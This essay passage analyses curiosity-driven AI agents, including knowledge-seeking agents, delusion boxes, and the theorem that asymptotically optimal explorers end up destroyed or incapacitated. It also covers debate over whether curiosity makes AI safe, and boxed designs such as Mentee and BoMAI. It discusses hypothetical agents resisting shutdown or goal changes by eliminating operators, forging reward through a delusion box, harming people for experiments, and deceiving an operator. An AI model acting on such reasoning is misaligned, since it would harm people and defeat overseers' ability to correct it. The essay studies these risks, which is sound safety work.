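The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are in a harder position because they have to blind themselves to use the box, and then they cannot watch for threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before it enters the box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma" because it needs information about the world to live longer, but gathering that information causes prediction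 errors.

### Why the knowledge seeker protects itself

According to Statement 7, the knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent. The argument for this uses a related agent that gets utility 1 for each wrong prediction. This agent must stay intact to make wrong predictions, because Ring and Orseau assume that a modified agent sees only a predictable 0. But staying intact is not enough, since an agent that sealed itself in a bunker might survive for a thousand years without seeing anything new, and its utility would be zero throughout.

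Survival is therefore useful to a knowledge seeker only as a means of learning more. Suppose the cabinet of six drawers has a seventh, which is also equally likely to be empty or hold a ball. Opening the seventh drawer has a known 10% chance of destroying the agent before it sees what is inside. A survival agent would never touch that drawer. An information seeker compares three plans:

| Plan | Expected information |
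|---|---|
| Leave the seventh drawer closed | 6 bits |
| Open the seventh drawer first | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 bits |
| Open the seventh drawer last | 6 + 0.9 = 6.9 bits |

If one of several drawers could kill it, a knowledge-seeking agent opens that one last, because dying earlier would keep it from learning what is in the others. This fits Ring and Orseau's remark that the threat of death makes the agent "somewhat more timorous". Once it has learned everything, it has no reason to preserve itself.

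A knowledge seeker in a rich world would take a very long time to run out of things to learn. Until then, an operator who wanted to switch it off or rewrite its goal would be an obstacle to further learning. The agent could respond with any of the methods that Ring and Orseau list for the goal-seeking agent, including eliminating threats, and nothing in its utility function favours the gentler ones.

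### Traps

Orseau told MIRI that a trap may attract an agent whose only goal is to predict well, but a knowledge-seeking agent assigns the trap no value because there is nothing to learn there. The KL-KSA, a knowledge-seeking agent designed by Orseau and colleagues, provably avoids inescapable traps.

A knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps it recognizes. A door that may lead to a trap is different, because going through it reveals whether it does. The agent should leave such a door until safer sources of information have run out, though it may go through sooner if it heavily discounts later information.

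*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much bleaker result about agents that explore to find reward. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward converges to the best possible in every computable environment. With probability 1, any such agent will either be destroyed or eventually become unable to cause its own destruction. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world can normally destroy itself, and losing that ability would mean losing many others.

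The proof starts from the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose the agent has walked off a ledge ten times, been hurt each time, and decided never to do it again. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the eleventh attempt earns the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that world too, so it cannot stop at ten attempts. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent must try every computable plan, of every finite length, infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

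Some of those plans are dangerous. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 1 in 23,000. Over infinitely many attempts, the chance falls to zero. The agent can escape destruction only if it stops having opportunities to try such plans.

The lemma requires that the true world contain no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. A delusion box provides one, because a reward seeker can use it to forge full reward forever. This does not protect the agents that researchers have designed, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything whether or not they can reach a heaven, according to Cohen and his co-authors.

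Asymptotic optimality depends only on how well an agent does from its present position. An agent in a trap satisfies it automatically, since nothing it could do there would be any better. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, but the theorem suggests that this assumption leaves out the most important part of exploring safely.

In this light, AIXI's reluctance to explore looks more sensible, even though it keeps AIXI from being asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it will always give 0. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe one, so the agent should try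 it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something.

The theorem does not directly cover a pure information seeker, which has no reward to optimize. Such an agent can postpone a dangerous experiment until last, but it has no separate reason to skip it.

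### The same rule applied to people

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited" to implementing artificial general intelligence because it does what its utility function describes, while the other three agents end up serving an inner value that no longer reflects the world. Their argument about self-deception is sound for the kinds of world they consider, but it does not address what the agent would do to anyone else. The utility function contains no term for human welfare, and Orseau designed the agent to need no teacher, so its makers cannot use rewards to tell it what they care about.

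A knowledge-seeking agent loses interest in a person for the same reason it leaves the delusion box. At first it can learn a lot from the person. As it learns to predict them, or learns the odds of whatever remains unpredictable, the information it expects to gain from further contact shrinks towards zero, and it leaves. It would not hate the person or wish them harm, but it would have no reason to avoid harming them if, for example, their house stood on the site of its next experiment.

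A knowledge-seeking agent may be more dangerous to people it does not yet understand. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to AI accidents, warns that a superintelligent system "might kill or torture humans to understand us better", or destroy the Earth because nobody has done so before. A knowledge-seeking agent ranks experiments by what they reveal, so it would choose a cruel experiment over a conversation if the experiment revealed more.

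The agent does have one reason to spare people, since it can learn some things from them only while they are alive. How much this matters depends on how heavily it discounts future information. Suppose, with invented figures, that talking to someone yields 1 bit a day for 1,000 days, and that a fatal brain scan yields 800 bits about other things. An agent that does not discount talks for 1,000 days and then kills the person with the scan, for a total of 1,800 bits. If it discounts by 1% a day, all the conversations together are worth about 100 bits at the start, so it kills the person with the scan immediately.

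### The argument that people are too interesting to harm

Several prominent people have nevertheless argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI friendly. Schmidhuber made this argument in a 2017 interview with The Hindu, headlined *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. He says elsewhere that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilization. According to VoiceRank's summary of a podcast interview, he also says they will be motivated to protect life.

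But Schmidhuber does not expect the interest to last. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicts that AIs will be fascinated by life until they understand it, after which other AIs will be their most interesting sources of information. He told the consulting firm BCG that one reason not to be afraid is that beings tend to care mostly about others like themselves. This argument relies on AIs not being interested in people, whereas his other argument for human safety relies on their interest. Schmidhuber (2024) combines the two in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk from November 2024. He predicts that AIs that set their own goals will solve many human problems in the near term, then move into space, where most matter and energy is. This assumes that they will leave the Earth alone as they go. Indifference gives them no reason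 to destroy it, but also none to spare it if its materials are useful and nearby.

Elon Musk made a similar case when he launched xAI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting. He therefore proposed to make xAI's systems "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. NBC San Diego reports that he preferred this to explicitly programming morality into an AI, which would require deciding whose morality to use.

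Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare the two halves. It might learn all it wanted about human flourishing and move on. Or it might decide that living people were an inefficient way to study people, scan them, and run simulations instead.

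Some of his other objections depend on how a designer defines curiosity. He suggests that an AI might replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex. An entropy-seeking agent could do that, but an information seeker has no reason to. He also imagines an AI that empties the solar system to be certain of every fact about it. That would suit an agent rewarded for predicting well, but an information seeker would be destroying things it had not yet studied. His points about boredom, experiments and simulations apply fully to the information seeker.

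Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the comparison with planets and moons. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with a taste for interesting things could find far more interesting uses for the matter and energy that people depend on, such as building other minds to study. Another supplement, *Taking the AI's Perspective*, applies this argument to Schmidhuber's reward for simple explanations, which an AI could earn from machines like the encryption box without needing people.

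This objection seems decisive. Musk's argument shows at most that people are more interesting than rocks. Curiosity would protect people only if they were the best use a curious agent could make of the resources they consume, if they remained so indefinitely, and if the agent preferred them healthy and free, as they are now, to people in laboratories. A very curious agent could accept that humanity is the most interesting thing in the solar system without any of these conditions holding.

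Getting curiosity into the system at all is also a problem. Alexander notes that training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals can produce that behaviour. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok was not a true knowledge seeker, so the episode is little evidence of how one would behave, but it does show that asking a language model to seek the truth does not reliably make it do so.

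Some researchers now treat unrequested curiosity in AI systems as a warning sign. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests leading models for it, along with other traits such as self-preservation and power-seeking, and defines it as exploring or seeking information beyond the assigned task or authorized scope. One test measures how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The other makes the model choose whether to explore something unknown when doing so would reduce safety. The tests measure rather different things, since asking what a user meant is usually helpful, while exploring despite the harm to safety is what critics of a purely curious AI worry about.

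### Agents that are curious only some of the time

A designer can also make curiosity one part of an agent that has another goal. BayesExp normally seeks reward, but at intervals it calculates how much information it could expect to gain by exploring as a KL-KSA would. If the amount is above a threshold, it explores for one "effective horizon", the number of steps after which later rewards hardly count, and then checks again. An agent that discounts rewards by 10% a step and ignores the last 1% of value has an effective horizon of 44 steps.

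The threshold falls over time, so BayesExp eventually investigates smaller and smaller uncertainties. With a prior of finite entropy, its exploration still becomes rarer, as Inq's does. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, so its average shortfall in reward shrinks to zero, which is not guaranteed for AIXI. One drawback, which Aslanides and colleagues note, is that the designer has to supply a schedule for lowering the threshold. A larger drawback is that the theorem about destruction applies to BayesExp. It also seeks reward, so if it finds a delusion box it has the usual reason to forge its reward.

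BayesExp can also waste effort, because information gain counts every fact equally. An agent whose job is to heat a room would investigate the wallpaper as much as the boiler if both were equally uncertain. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure that takes the reward structure into account, and proves that exploring enough by this measure is both necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality. This makes exploration more relevant to the task but no safer, because the same theorem applies to any agent that reaches asymptotic optimality.

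Mentee, the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose in response to their own theorem, does not explore by itself. It either takes the action it believes will earn most reward or lets a mentor act in its place. The mentor could be a human or another agent that its designers already trust. The probability of handing over at a given step is

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)}

Here m is the length of a possible period of mentoring, and k, which runs from 0 to m − 1, is how many steps ago that period could have started. V(m, k) is the information Mentee expected at that time to gain from the period, about the mentor's habits as well as the environment. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for help. For each m there are at most m values of k, so the fractions in front add up to no more than 1/(m(m + 1)). These bounds add up to 1 over all m, which keeps β a valid probability.

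Mentee's curiosity therefore determines when it asks for help, and the mentor chooses what to try. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, as long as Mentee does not become ever more far-sighted. But Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best possible behaviour, because it may never learn the results of actions the mentor never tries.

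Mentee was tested in *AIXIjs* on a 10-by-10 grid where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee had a large advantage because its mentor knew where the traps were, which human mentors will not always know. A perfect mentor makes Mentee's exploration safe, but Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it misjudged an action the mentor had never shown it.

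*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a related agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), designed to limit the danger to people outside. Like Mentee, it leaves exploration to a mentor. It works in episodes, in a sealed room with a human operator who reads its messages and types in its rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, which is already fixed by the time its actions can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase that reward.

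BoMAI also has to believe this. It might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number after the episode. The designers therefore give it a prior that penalizes each model of the world for every unit of memory it uses during an episode. If each unit halved a model's weight, a model that needed ten extra units to track outside events would start with 1/1,024 of the weight of one that didn't need them. Assuming that accurate models of the dangerous kind always need more memory than harmless ones, the designers prove that BoMAI probably settles on harmless models eventually, and that a harsher penalty brings the probability as close to 1 as desired.

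The drawback is that the agent is very restricted. BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world many times, so nobody can run it, and the proof covers only its eventual behaviour, not its behaviour while learning. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Inside the room, BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, even if they are wrong. Its designers suggest asking it, in a later episode, for the best argument against its own proposal. They think people could correct this kind of deception by trial and error, because an agent with no interest in the outside world would not try to stop them.
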